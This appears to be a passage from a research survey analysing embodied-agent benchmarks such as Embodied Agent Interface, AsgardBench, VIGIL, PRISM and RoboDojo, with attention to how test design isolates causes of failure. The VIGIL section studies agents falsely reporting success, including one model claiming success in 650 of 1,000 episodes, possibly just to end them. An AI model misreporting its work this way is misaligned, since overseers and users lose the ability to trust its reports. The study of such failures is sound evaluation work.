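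Problems with perception or motor control can't explain these zeros, but poor exploration could, as well as poor planning. Like the motor-command policies in BEHAVIOR-1K, the agents may never have come across a reward by chance. If a chore required six particular actions in a row, an agent choosing randomly among Mini-BEHAVIOR's 15 actions would get them right about once in 11 million tries (15⁶ ≈ 11.4 million).

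The researchers then added rewards for partial progress on the two harder chores, such as opening the cabinet. The agent now made moderate progress with the dishes but remained stuck at an early stage with the pots and pans. This suggests that the scarce reward was part of the problem with the dishes. However, the agent trained with the original reward may have made some progress too, since it would have scored zero even if it had opened the cabinet and picked up a plate. Counting completed steps for both agents would make the comparison fair.

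Memory is another possible cause. An agent that sees only 7 × 7 cells has to remember where it saw the soap, but one that sees the whole grid does not, so running the same algorithm with both views would show how much memory matters. A lack of practice may also contribute, since Truong and colleagues gave their fastest-training robots 500 times as many steps. At 600 steps per second, simulating a hundred times more practice for a Mini-BEHAVIOR agent would take two days on the laptop. A gridworld's speed therefore helps with diagnosis mainly by letting researchers test successive explanations quickly.

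### Embodied Agent Interface: four separate tests

Language models largely avoid the exploration problem, because they have read about washing pans. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, tested 18 of them on 100 BEHAVIOR activities and 338 instructions from VirtualHome, an older household simulator that represents activities as short programs. The models receive a written list of objects, their states and the relations between them. They never see an image or control a joint. Li and colleagues divided the work into four tests:

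| Test | What the model produces | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Goal predicates for an instruction in plain English | Comparison with the correct predicates |
| Subgoal decomposition | A series of intermediate states | A search program looks for actions that reach each state, and a simulator runs them |
| Action sequencing | A list of actions | A simulator runs the list and checks the goal |
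| Transition modelling | The conditions and effects of each action | Comparison with experts' rules, and a test of whether a planning program can use the model's rules |

Existing data or conventional programs supply the output of every part of the system that isn't being tested. They serve as oracle components, like those in ALFWorld's 3D tests. In action sequencing, for instance, the model receives the correct goal, so it can't fail by misunderstanding the instruction.

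For action sequencing, the benchmark also classifies errors. Suppose an apple is in a closed refrigerator and the goal is to have it on the table. The made-up plans below leave out the walking steps.

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Open refrigerator, grasp apple, place on table | Success |
| Grasp apple, place on table | Missing step: the refrigerator is still closed |
| Open refrigerator, close refrigerator, grasp apple, place on table | Wrong order |
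| Open refrigerator, open refrigerator, grasp apple, place on table | Additional step |
| Open apple | Affordance error: an apple doesn't open |
| Open refrigerator, grasp pear | Hallucination, if there is no pear in the home |
| Open refrigerator, grasp apple, place on counter | The plan runs, but the goal is not met |

GPT-4o reached the goal in 47 of the 100 BEHAVIOR activities. Of its 100 plans, 53 ran to the end, but six of those missed the goal. Another 36 lacked a step, nine had steps in the wrong order, and two had other errors. Better vision would not have fixed most of the failures, which involved an unmet condition like the closed refrigerator door. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, reached the goal in 81 activities, and only six of its plans lacked a step.

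Across all four tests, o1-preview had the highest average on BEHAVIOR in 2024, with 74.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second with 64.2%.

### The same ability in two simulators

A model's results on the same test could differ greatly between the two simulators, although the names of the four tests suggest that each measures one ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.7% for goal interpretation on BEHAVIOR and 33.0% on VirtualHome, but for subgoal decomposition it scored 39.0% on BEHAVIOR and 89.1% on VirtualHome. Li and colleagues attribute this to BEHAVIOR activities needing longer plans, averaging 14.6 steps compared with 8.8 on VirtualHome, and to VirtualHome's goals involving a larger range of possible states.

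The goal interpretation score gives some further clues. It is an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the model's predicates that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct predicates that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found most of the goals but added many wrong ones. Its recall was 69.6% and its precision was 21.7%, which gives an F1 score of 33.0%. Models often listed intermediate states as goals. For example, GPT-4o included an open freezer as a goal for the task "drink".

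Some other errors come from the benchmark's conventions. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table, while the correct answer has it on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and expect the listener to use a plate. The distinction matters because a robot needs to know about the plate. But the models may only have followed the wording too closely, so this error doesn't show that they would serve chicken without a plate.

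### Scores in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 competition tested how much of the remaining failure could be fixed. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on hidden tasks from both simulators. *ReCAPA* (2026), which introduces a planning system, adds scores for Claude Sonnet 4. The averages below are only roughly comparable because the competition used new tasks.

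| System | BEHAVIOR | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | 74.9% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition baseline | 73.4% | 61.2% |
| SingaX, second place | 87.3% | 81.4% |
| AxisTilted2, first place | 98.5% | 81.7% |

In *Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making*, the winners, Pradeep and Sreekala (2025), describe using the benchmark's own checker to prepare training data. A large model answered a practice task, the checker listed its errors, and the model tried again, up to eight times. They then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. According to Bao and colleagues, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 98.0% on BEHAVIOR action sequencing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.0%.

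Such a small model is unlikely to be a better general planner than Gemini. Its training covered this simulator's rules, while Gemini had them only in its instructions. Bao and colleagues conclude that large models mostly fail because of a "human-simulator mismatch". People leave steps such as opening the refrigerator unstated, but a simulator requires them. SingaX addressed this without training by adding rules such as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting" to the instructions. It also chose among answers from three model families, so its score doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

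The result also suggests that a high-scoring model may have learned one checker's requirements and, like the script that solved every ALFWorld game, may not plan well anywhere else. In the same year, the winning robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which uses the full simulation, completed 12.4% of its episodes. Part of the gap between 98% and 12% must come from what the symbols leave out, such as images and motor control, though the systems and many of the chores also differed. Bao and colleagues point out that valid symbolic actions always succeed, so no model has to notice that a jar has slipped and try again. They recommend adding images, continuous control and random failures to future tests. The next edition, Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026* (2026), dropped BEHAVIOR and kept only VirtualHome, where there was more room for improvement.

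The format of an answer can lower a planning score. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested two language models with 7 billion parameters on VirtualHome. Without changing the models, it replaced each model's single most likely answer with the most common of five generated answers, after discarding any with an invalid format. OpenPangu-7B's success at action sequencing rose from 14.4% to 32.6%, and at subgoal decomposition from 40.6% to 73.3%. Qwen2.5-7B, which already followed formats better, gained only three and five points. This suggests that many of OpenPangu's apparent planning failures were formatting errors, although voting may also have removed some bad plans. Counting the failures that remained after the format check alone would separate the two effects.

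The problem also occurs outside text. In tests on several simulated robots, Anthropic found that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the model.

### A puzzle with true and false observations

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested a case where a model's score with correct symbols may not be an upper bound on its score with images, even though the symbols spare the model from having to interpret what it sees.

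Zenkri and Brock used a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with two sliding bars and two rotating levers on a wooden panel. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The solver has to discover these dependencies by trying to move the parts. OpenAI's o1 chose which part to move, a real robot arm tried to move it, and the model then received a new observation. The goal was to move the final lever within 20 attempts. They ran ten trials with colour images, ten with colour and depth images, and ten with a correct written list of every part's position.

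The model solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials with each kind of input, but at different speeds. It reached eight successes within 11 steps with colour images and within 15 with the correct list. Depth images generally fell in between. On this basis, the paper states that the model performed best with raw images and worst with perfect information. The evidence is weak because each figure is the finishing time of a single trial, the eighth fastest of ten, and another ten trials could easily reverse the order.

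The correct list contained enough information to solve the puzzles. A simple strategy modelled on how people solve them used the same list, solved every trial, and reached eight successes within nine steps. o1's two failures with the correct list therefore point to a weakness in how it used the information. In four of the ten trials with the list, the model also misreported what its last action had done, although its input contained the answer.

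With colour images, o1 misread the outcome of its actions in 22% of steps, compared with 27% with depth images and 5% with the list. Zenkri and Brock suspected that these mistakes were helping it. When a part doesn't move, a correct observation looks the same as the one before, and the model may repeat a sequence of moves that has already failed. A mistaken observation can lead it to try different moves.

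To test this, they removed the images and the robot and had GPT-4o, a cheaper model, try to solve a simulated lockbox from written states. With a set probability, the simulation reported the opposite of what the model's last action had done, but the puzzle itself stayed the same. They ran 30 trials at each of seven false-report rates from 0% to 60%. The model succeeded in 23% of trials with no false reports and in about two thirds at the 40% rate, then did worse at higher rates. The increase from 23% is unlikely to be due to chance, even though 40% was the best of the six nonzero rates.

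This is much stronger evidence than the robot trials because only the accuracy of the reports changed. It shows that false information can help a particular model on a particular puzzle but, as Zenkri and Brock acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the same thing happened with the real robot. The robot results also don't fit the explanation perfectly. The model misread depth images most often, at a rate closer to the 40% that helped, yet it was slower with them than with colour images.

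### Were repeated moves the cause?

Zenkri and Brock then looked for loops in the simulated trials, counting one whenever a sequence of at least three moves occurred twice in a trial. Without false reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop. At the best error rate, loops were about 26% less common. Across the experiment, success was lower where loops were more frequent (a correlation of −0.69).

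This pattern would also appear if loops were harmless. A successful trial ends early, while a failed one runs to the step limit and has more chances to repeat moves. With four parts to choose from, only 64 sequences of three moves are possible, so random moves would produce a loop by this definition in roughly three quarters of 20-step trials, but in fewer than one in five 10-step trials. Anything that helped the model finish sooner would therefore have reduced the number of loops.

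A fairer comparison would count loops only in the first few steps of every trial. A better test would give the model correct reports and forbid it to repeat a sequence that has already failed. If its success then rose to two thirds, repetition would be the likely cause of the earlier failures, and the false reports would have helped only because they happened to interrupt it.

### Perfect information as an upper bound

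The lockbox matters for oracle tests in general. The estimate that at least 15% of FILM's episodes needed both visual corrections assumed that correct information never turns a success into a failure. GPT-4o's results show that this assumption can fail. A model with two weaknesses may do worse after one is fixed, if that weakness had been partly hiding the other.

Oracle tests are still useful. There is no obvious reason why a misplaced table would help FILM's conventional path planner. The risk is greater for a language model that uses its own history to choose its next action. If such a model scores 60% with symbols and 70% with images, the images may contain useful details that the symbols omit, the symbols may be in a format the model handles poorly, or perception errors may happen to interrupt an unhelpful pattern of actions.

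A benchmark can separate these explanations by changing accuracy and format independently. Adding errors to a written list, as in the simulated lockbox, changes its accuracy but not its format. Turning the model's own reading of each image into the same kind of list, and then correcting that list, would show how much its perceptual errors hurt or help. The robot experiment compared images with text, so accuracy and format changed together.

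Zenkri and Brock tested only one lockbox, and both models in their study are now old. Newer models may not get stuck in the same way. Repeating the simulated test with a newer model would take few resources, since it needs no robot or renderer.

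## AsgardBench, VIGIL and PRISM: 3D homes designed to separate causes of failure

A symbolic test can't show whether an agent would notice a dirty mug, because the agent reads in a list that the mug is dirty. Three benchmarks from 2026 return to 3D homes but limit other causes of failure. AsgardBench restricts the agent's actions, VIGIL splits the score in two, and PRISM sorts tasks by the ability they are supposed to test. The tested models are now outdated, so the scores matter less here than how much each design reveals about a failure.

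### AsgardBench: chores that force a change of plan

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) uses the rooms of AI2-THOR, the simulator behind ALFRED, but removes navigation and grasping. The agent instead has 12 commands. For example, "find mug" places the agent in front of the mug at the right distance and height, and "put cabinet" tries one cabinet after another until the object fits.

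At each turn, the model receives two images of the scene, one from before its last action and one from after. It also gets the rules of the simulated home, the names of the objects, its own notes, and a list of its past actions, each marked "success" or "failure". It then writes a plan for the rest of the chore, but the simulator carries out only the first step before the next turn.

The benchmark has 108 task instances of 12 types, and all but six take place in kitchens. Instances of the same type differ in where objects are and what state they are in. In one chore, the agent has to drink a mug of coffee, then wash the mug and put it away. The steps this takes depend on details that aren't in the instruction. If the mug already contains coffee, the agent can drink it immediately. If the mug is dirty, the agent has to wash it first, and if there is a potato in the sink, the tap won't turn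 on until the agent moves the potato.

A scripted program with complete knowledge of the room solved every instance before it entered the benchmark, so impossible tasks can't explain the failures. The step limit might explain some of them, because an episode ends after at most twice the steps the script needed (or 20 steps, for short chores), and an agent that would have finished later fails.

### Removing images and explaining errors

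Claude Opus 4.5 completed 76.5% of the instances with images and 36.1% without them. Gemini 3 Pro completed 72.5% with images and 35.2% without, and GPT-5.2 completed 71.3% and 25.0%. The images clearly help, but the ranking of the three models is not established, because with 108 instances a score near 75% has a margin of error of about eight points.

Tupini and colleagues also tested some models with explanations of failed actions in place of the one-word signals:

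| Model | Images, brief signals | Images, explanations | No images, brief signals | No images, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 35.2% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6% | 36.1% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 41.2% | 4.2% | 8.6% |

Qwen and GLM performed about equally well in the standard test. With explanations but no images, Qwen did at least as well as it did with images, while GLM did much worse. Explanations raised GPT-4o's score by 18 points when it had images and by only four when it didn't. The paper states that explanations helped every model, but they slightly lowered Kimi's score when it had images.

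According to the announcement of Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, researchers can vary the feedback to find out whether an improvement comes from better perception, memory or planning. The explanations in the feedback don't separate these causes cleanly, because some make up for poor perception and others for poor planning. For example, one message says that the egg is not visible, which the agent should have noticed itself. Another says that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it, a rule that was already in the instructions. Counting how often each kind of message preceded a successful correction would help to distinguish the causes.

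Removing the images also differs from correcting what the agent sees, which Min and colleagues did with FILM. Claude's 40-point drop measures how much the images helped it, not how much it lost by misreading them. Models do misread images, as when GPT-4o mistook a reflection for flames and concluded that the pan was on fire. To find out how many failures come from such mistakes, researchers could give the model a correct list of which dishes are dirty and which appliances are on. Without that test, a failure in AsgardBench could still be due to either perception or planning.

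Claude completed a third of the instances without images. It may have inferred some of what it couldn't see from the brief signals, since a failed attempt to drink suggests that the mug is empty. An agent could also wash every dish as a precaution. Kimi still completed 14.2% of the instances with neither images nor signals, so a plan written in advance is enough for at least some of them.

In Tupini and colleagues' full results, four of the eight models tested did worse without the image from before the last action and four did better, including Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 72.5% to 78.7%. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that models did consistently worse without the image. Scores also varied between identical runs, so many of these differences may be chance.

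### VIGIL: reaching the goal and reporting it

An agent can turn on a lamp, fail to notice that it has finished, and wander off. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, introduced VIGIL to separate this failure from never reaching the lamp. The agent has to end each episode with a report, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off", and a program compares the report with the true state of the home. Each episode gets two scores:

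- W is 1 if the goal state holds at the end.
- B is 1 if the goal state holds and the agent has reported it correctly.

The agent receives one camera image per step and no signal that an action has worked. It navigates on its own and acts on objects by choosing a point in the image. The 1,000 episodes run in AI2-THOR and are split equally among eight task families. The first four families in the table test single skills, and the other four combine them. The last two columns give W and B for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open model InternVL3.5-38B.

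| Task family | Step limit | Doubao W / B | InternVL W / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on a visible object | 5 | 76.8% / 75.2% | 79.2% / 16.0% |
| Walk up to a visible object | 12 | 44.8% / 41.6% | 57.6% / 18.4% |
| Find an object that is out of view | 20 | 29.6% / 29.6% | 50.4% / 36.8% |
| Report whether an object is open or on | 5 | 94.4% / 80.0% | 86.4% / 55.2% |
| Walk to an object and use it | 25 | 42.4% / 37.6% | 31.2% / 7.2% |
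| Find an object and use it | 35 | 5.6% / 4.8% | 7.2% / 0.0% |
| Move objects in several steps | 30 | 19.2% / 17.6% | 5.6% / 4.8% |
| Clear an obstacle, then use an object | 40 | 10.4% / 10.4% | 1.6% / 0.8% |
| All | | 40.4% / 37.1% | 39.9% / 17.4% |

The models reach the goal state equally often, but Doubao's B is more than twice InternVL's. Claude Sonnet 4 has a B close to InternVL's for a nearly opposite reason, as the counts for each model's 1,000 episodes show:

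| Outcome | Doubao | InternVL | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state reached | 404 | 399 | 252 |
| Reached and correctly reported | 371 | 174 | 211 |
| Reached, but no report | 17 | 201 | 15 |
| Success claimed falsely | 353 | 49 | 650 |

InternVL often reaches the goal but keeps acting, mostly by walking around. Claude reports success in most episodes, whether or not it has done anything. Their success rates are only four points apart, but a developer would need to fix different things in each model.

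Chen and colleagues focus on the gap between W and B. This gap can be misleading because it can't exceed W. Claude's gap is only four points, largely because Claude rarely reaches the goal. Dividing B by W gives the share of reached goals that the agent reported correctly, which is 92% for Doubao, 84% for Claude and 44% for InternVL. This share leaves out Claude's 650 false claims, so the counts are still needed.

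### Why an agent doesn't report

A missing report doesn't prove that the agent failed to notice its success. In the first family of tasks, clicking on an object changes nothing in the home and brings no confirmation, so InternVL may have been unsure whether its click had counted. That doubt can't fully explain the missing reports, because InternVL correctly reported fewer than a quarter of the goals it reached in the family where the agent walks to an object and uses it. In those tasks, an action such as opening a refrigerator does change the next image.

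Agents may also reach some goals by accident. In the search tasks, the goal counts as reached once the object has appeared in view, even if the agent didn't recognise it. In the task family where the agent only reports an object's state, W requires only that the object is visible at the end, which it already is at the start. One very small model scored 12.7% on W overall, nearly all of it from this family, and zero on B.

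The format of the report can also cause failures. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model trained for robotics, had a W of 94.4% and a B of zero on questions about an object's state, because it answered only "success" or "fail" instead of naming a state such as "open" or "on". Its B of zero is therefore weak evidence about whether it could see the difference between states.

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents fail to report because they get stuck and run out of steps. They gave the agents two extra signals, for objects out of reach and for blocked paths. Doubao's B rose by 12.6 points. InternVL ran into obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but its B rose by only 1.5 points and its W didn't improve. Getting stuck is therefore probably not InternVL's main problem, although it still happened often.

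False claims of success are also ambiguous. Across the ten models in the main comparison, 65% to 88% of them came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may misjudge the situation or may report success just to end the episode, and they don't claim that their labels identify an internal cause. To investigate missing reports, researchers could save each episode when the goal is first reached and ask the model in a separate copy whether the task is finished. If InternVL answered correctly, its problem would be deciding to stop, not recognising success.

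### PRISM: three tiers of tasks

Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built five photorealistic apartments with four to eight rooms each. A language model proposed tasks, and people carried them out in the simulator to check that they were possible. The final 300 tasks fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Example | Tasks | Involve several rooms | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Average of seven models |
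|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Move the computer mouse to the dresser | 120 | 38% | 91.7% | 66.7% | 79.7% |
| Reasoning | "The room is really dim. I need more light." | 90 | 0% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| Long-horizon | Put away a pillow and a mouse, and close the toilet cover | 90 | 46% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 63.5% |

In these tests, Lim and colleagues give the models a correct list of the visible objects and a correct inventory of every room, instead of images of the photorealistic apartments. A memory module summarises progress and predicts which room to visit next, and a planning module chooses one of 21 actions. Each module is a separate call to the language model. Researchers can replace perception, memory and planning separately.

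The stated aim is to find which capability is "most likely responsible for failure". Lim and colleagues conclude that models have little trouble with clearly named objects. They regard vague requests as a bottleneck for every model and say that weaker models collapse on long tasks.

### Does PRISM identify the capability responsible?

The Basic and Reasoning tiers differ in the number of rooms their tasks involve as well as in how vaguely the tasks are worded. Many Basic tasks involve several rooms, which makes them harder, while every Reasoning task stays in one room. A fair comparison therefore uses only single-room tasks. On average, the seven models completed about 86% of these in the Basic tier and 69% in the Reasoning tier, a gap of 17 points instead of the ten in the table. The wider gap strengthens the case that the Reasoning tier is harder.

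Vague wording isn't necessarily what makes the Reasoning tasks harder. They cover different chores, such as making coffee or freshening up, and GPT-5.2 took an average of 24 steps on them, compared with 14 on Basic tasks. Some requests are also hardly vague, for example that someone left the oven door open and it needs closing. A better test would pair instructions for the same chore in the same room, such as "turn on the lamp" and "the room is really dim", so that any difference in success would come from the wording.

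The Reasoning scores also vary surprisingly little. The seven models score between 20% and 82% on long tasks but only between 66% and 72% on Reasoning tasks, where the weak Flash Lite almost equals GPT-5.2. If the tier measured an ability that differs between these models, the scores should probably vary more. Perhaps all the models fail on the same tasks. Lim and colleagues mark an agent wrong if it responds to "I'm tired" by going to a sofa instead of a bed, although many people would accept either. But people completed 92% of a sample of PRISM tasks, so most goals must be clear enough. Listing the tasks that every model failed would show whether a few questionable goals lower all the scores.

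Lim and colleagues attribute Flash Lite's 20% on long tasks to "context saturation", in which earlier text crowds later parts of the task out of the model's input. But their memory module keeps only the last ten steps, which they say elsewhere prevents saturation. They also interpret the model's heavy use of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, as a sign of excessive reasoning. Flash Lite used 245,000 tokens per long task and GPT-5.2 used 127,000, but Flash Lite also took far more steps. On average, Flash Lite used about 4,800 tokens per step and GPT-5.2 used 4,200. If the averages include failed episodes, as their size suggests, most of Flash Lite's extra tokens come from taking more steps.

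The module tests, all with GPT-5.2, are better controlled because the tasks stay the same:

| Change to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| No summary of progress | 38% |
| No room inventory | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the memory module | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planning module | 72% |
| A vision-language model identifies the objects | 62% |
| 40% of visible objects hidden at random | 64% |
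| A person does everything | 92% |

The agent clearly depends on having a summary, but this doesn't show that poor summaries caused the complete agent's failures in 26% of episodes, because it had a summary in all of them. Finding the cause would require replacing the memory or planning module with a better one. Swapping in Claude made almost no difference, and a person replaced both modules at once. Having a person write the summaries while GPT-5.2 chose the actions, and then the reverse, would show which module accounts for more of the 18-point gap.

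Small samples limit the other comparisons. Lim and colleagues argue that a vision-language model's systematic mistakes do more harm than hiding 40% of objects at random. They describe a subset of 45 tasks, but all the rates are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 episodes better. With 50 episodes, the difference between 62% and 64% is one episode.

PRISM's tiers can therefore show that a model does worse on one group of tasks than on another. That difference suggests which capability to investigate, but it isn't enough evidence to call that capability "most likely responsible" for the failures.

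### Three ways to control a test

Each design leaves a different ambiguity:

| | AsgardBench | VIGIL | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Fewer and simpler actions | Separate scores for doing and reporting | Tiers of tasks |
| What the agent receives | Images and brief signals | Images only | Correct object lists in the main tests |
| What remains mixed | Misread images and poor plans | Misjudged states, reporting habits and answer format | Vague wording, type of chore and length |

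Splitting the score loses the least because it doesn't require a simpler task. A benchmark with full physics could also include a final report. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrongly classified a chore as finished, and a separate reporting score would have counted those cases. The report adds a new way to fail, as RoboBrain's zero shows, so the score for reaching the goal should always appear beside the reporting score.

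Restricting actions removes causes of failure completely, but it hides how faults affect one another. In Habitat 2.0, a badly parked robot also had a bad view, which led to wrong plans. AsgardBench always places the agent correctly, so this can't happen. VIGIL keeps some of these interactions because the agent has to navigate on its own. PRISM's correct object lists prevent an unseen refrigerator from misleading the memory module, except in the perception tests.

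None of the three simulates grasping or real-time action. A valid "pick up" command always succeeds, and the simulation pauses until the model issues its next command. A model could therefore do well on all three and still be too slow or too clumsy for a real kitchen. Simplified commands also leave some problems with the interface. When people failed PRISM tasks, they had mostly stood too far from an object, although Lim and colleagues say that their checks on actions ensure that differences in scores reflect reasoning.

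Comparing results from AsgardBench and PRISM can suggest a cause of failure that neither benchmark isolates. GPT-5.2 led GLM-4.6V by 41 points in AsgardBench, where models must interpret images, and by 13 points in PRISM, where they receive lists. The gap may be wider in AsgardBench because GLM mainly has trouble with images, but the tasks and rules also differ. A better test would run GLM in PRISM twice, once with the correct lists and once with its own reading of the images.

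### Was photorealism ever the obstacle?

These benchmarks show that researchers can keep 3D images and still learn something about why an agent failed. None of them compares more realistic images with less realistic ones, so they don't show that photorealism is harmless. Tupini and colleagues call AI2-THOR photorealistic on their project page, but warn in the paper that results may differ in more photorealistic environments. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about VIGIL. PRISM has the most realistic apartments, but its main tests don't use the images. The drop from 74% to 62% when a vision-language model identified the objects measures the difficulty of recognizing them visually, which might be just as great with cartoon images.

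Some failures in AsgardBench came from images that weren't realistic enough. AI2-THOR shows a held object floating at the bottom of the image with no hand, so a mug the agent is holding can look like it's standing on a table. Tupini and colleagues added a translucent hand. Without the hand, all six models they tested scored lower, though some only slightly, and GLM fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. Sliced bread also looked almost the same as a whole loaf, so they moved the slices apart.

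Other studies have varied realism directly. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) tested vision-language-action models in simulated scenes before and after adding real backgrounds and more realistic textures. The change had little effect on results in the selected categories, and the strongest model stayed ahead. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), policies did better on five real-robot tasks after training with more photorealistic images, although the gains were small beyond a medium level of photorealism. Training with realistic physics instead of distorted gravity, friction and bounciness helped less, but that comparison depends on how strongly the researchers distorted the physics.

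*ENACT* compared simulated images with real ones by asking models to put shuffled images or actions from a chore into the right order. Results in three real scenes followed the same trends as in the BEHAVIOR simulator, with only a limited difference. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the camera's lens or viewpoint was unlike a human eye's, so images can cause errors for reasons unrelated to their realism.

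Photorealism therefore doesn't seem to be a major obstacle for these models, and it can help in training. There is less evidence for long household chores, where an agent has to notice small details such as a dirty plate. As with ReALFRED, rendering the same scenes in two visual styles would test this directly. AsgardBench's instances would suit such a test because many of them depend on small details.

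## RoboDojo: simulated scores compared with real robots

In AsgardBench, VIGIL and PRISM, a valid command to pick something up is assumed to work. Someone who wants a kitchen robot could object that such commands often fail in practice, and this is the strongest case for realism. People test robots in simulation to learn which one would do better in a real home, so a benchmark should rank robots in the order of how well they would do there. If it doesn't, explaining why robots fail in the benchmark may only help laboratories fix problems that real robots don't have.

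Researchers can check a benchmark's ranking by testing the same policies in simulation and on real robots. RoboDojo, which appeared in July 2026, includes both kinds of test.

### What counts as a good prediction

A simulator can predict how policies will compare on real robots even if its scores are far too high. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated episodes but in only 30%, 20% and 10% of real trials. The sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real performance, is 60 percentage points for each policy. The simulator still ranks them correctly, with the right differences between their scores, so a laboratory that relied on it would pick the best policy.

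Two statistics measure this kind of agreement. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, as they do here. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so if the real results were 30%, 29% and 1%, it would still be 1, while Pearson's would fall to 0.88.

In an early check of this kind for indoor navigation, Kadian and colleagues in 2019 ran the same agents on a real robot in a laboratory and in a scanned copy of that laboratory in Habitat. With the settings used in a Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. The agents had learned to slide along walls, which Habitat allowed but the real robot couldn't do. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.84.

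In 2024, SIMPLER applied the idea to robot arms. Its developers rebuilt existing real test set-ups in simulation and matched the camera images and the arm's response to commands. They also used mean maximum rank violation, which penalises the simulator more for ranking two policies in the wrong order when their real performance differs widely. For each policy, the measure takes the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy the simulator misordered with it, then averages these gaps over all policies.

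### RoboDojo's simulated and real tasks

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones, all for two-armed robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups: precision, memory, long tasks, generalisation to changed scenes, and "open" tasks, whose goals don't appear in the training data. Each task has 50 episodes.

The real tasks use three kinds of robot, with six tasks per robot and ten trials per task. Before each trial, an operator lines up the objects with a transparent picture of the intended layout, so every policy starts from nearly the same state. Three evaluators then score the trial independently. The 180 trials of the VLA π0.5 took 202 minutes, or 67 seconds each including the reset. Real tests of short tasks can therefore be fairly quick, although they need robots and people to supervise them.

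Ten policies had been tested on real robots by July. π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 12.8%. Experts who operated the same robots remotely succeeded in every trial, so the hardware can do all 18 tasks. In simulation, the best of 30 policies averaged 8.8%, and human experts averaged 76.0%.

Oddly, experts failed a quarter of the simulated episodes and none of the real ones. The simulator's physics, the virtual-reality controls or the choice of tasks could each explain this. The results don't show which, because Chen and colleagues deliberately did not build matching pairs of simulated and real tasks. They wanted the real tests to expose problems that the simulation misses, not to measure how well skills transfer between the two.

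### Calculating the correlation of 0.81

Zhou and colleagues, who had traced RoboTwin's false contacts, found seven tasks that RoboDojo includes both in simulation and on real robots. They ran eight models on the simulated versions, with 360 episodes per model, and compared the results with the public real-robot scores. By then, two newer models had overtaken π0.5.

| Model | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated rank | Real rank | Squared difference |
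|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0 | 39.7% | 31.7% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenWAM | 19.4% | 24.4% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 17.1% | 12.8% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 15.8% | 3.3% | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| π0 | 3.6% | 1.7% | 6 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 8 | 7.5 | 0.25 |

Two models tie for last place on the real robots, so each gets the rank 7.5. The squared differences add up to 15.5, and for n models Spearman's correlation is approximately

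1 − 6 × 15.5 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 93/504 ≈ 0.82

The rank correlation, calculated exactly for tied ranks, is 0.81, as Zhou and colleagues report. Pearson's correlation for the same scores is 0.88. The simulator puts four of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, but the real success rates in those pairs differ by at most 5.5 points, and the mean maximum rank violation is 2.3 points. The model with the highest simulated score also performed best on real robots.

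Eight models is a small sample. If they were a random sample of robot models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.97. Much of the agreement also comes from the two strongest models, which are easy to tell apart from the others. The correlation among the other six is only 0.55. The same calculation for the ten policies from July, with all 42 simulated and all 18 real tasks, gives 0.63. RoboTwin's correlation was higher, at 0.97 after its physics engine was repaired, but it came from only five models.

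### What the agreement depends on

The simulated scores in the table cover seven tasks, while the real scores cover all 18. The most conspicuous disagreement is that X-VLA did far better than InternVLA-A1 in simulation but succeeded in only 6 of 180 trials on real robots, compared with 13 for InternVLA-A1. Five of InternVLA-A1's seven extra successes came from standing up bottles and storing things in a safe, which are not among the seven shared tasks. On the shared tasks, InternVLA-A1 succeeded in 7 of 70 real trials and X-VLA in 5. All 12 successes came from stacking bowls. X-VLA's large lead in simulation didn't carry over to real robots, but the real results hardly show that InternVLA-A1 is better at these tasks.

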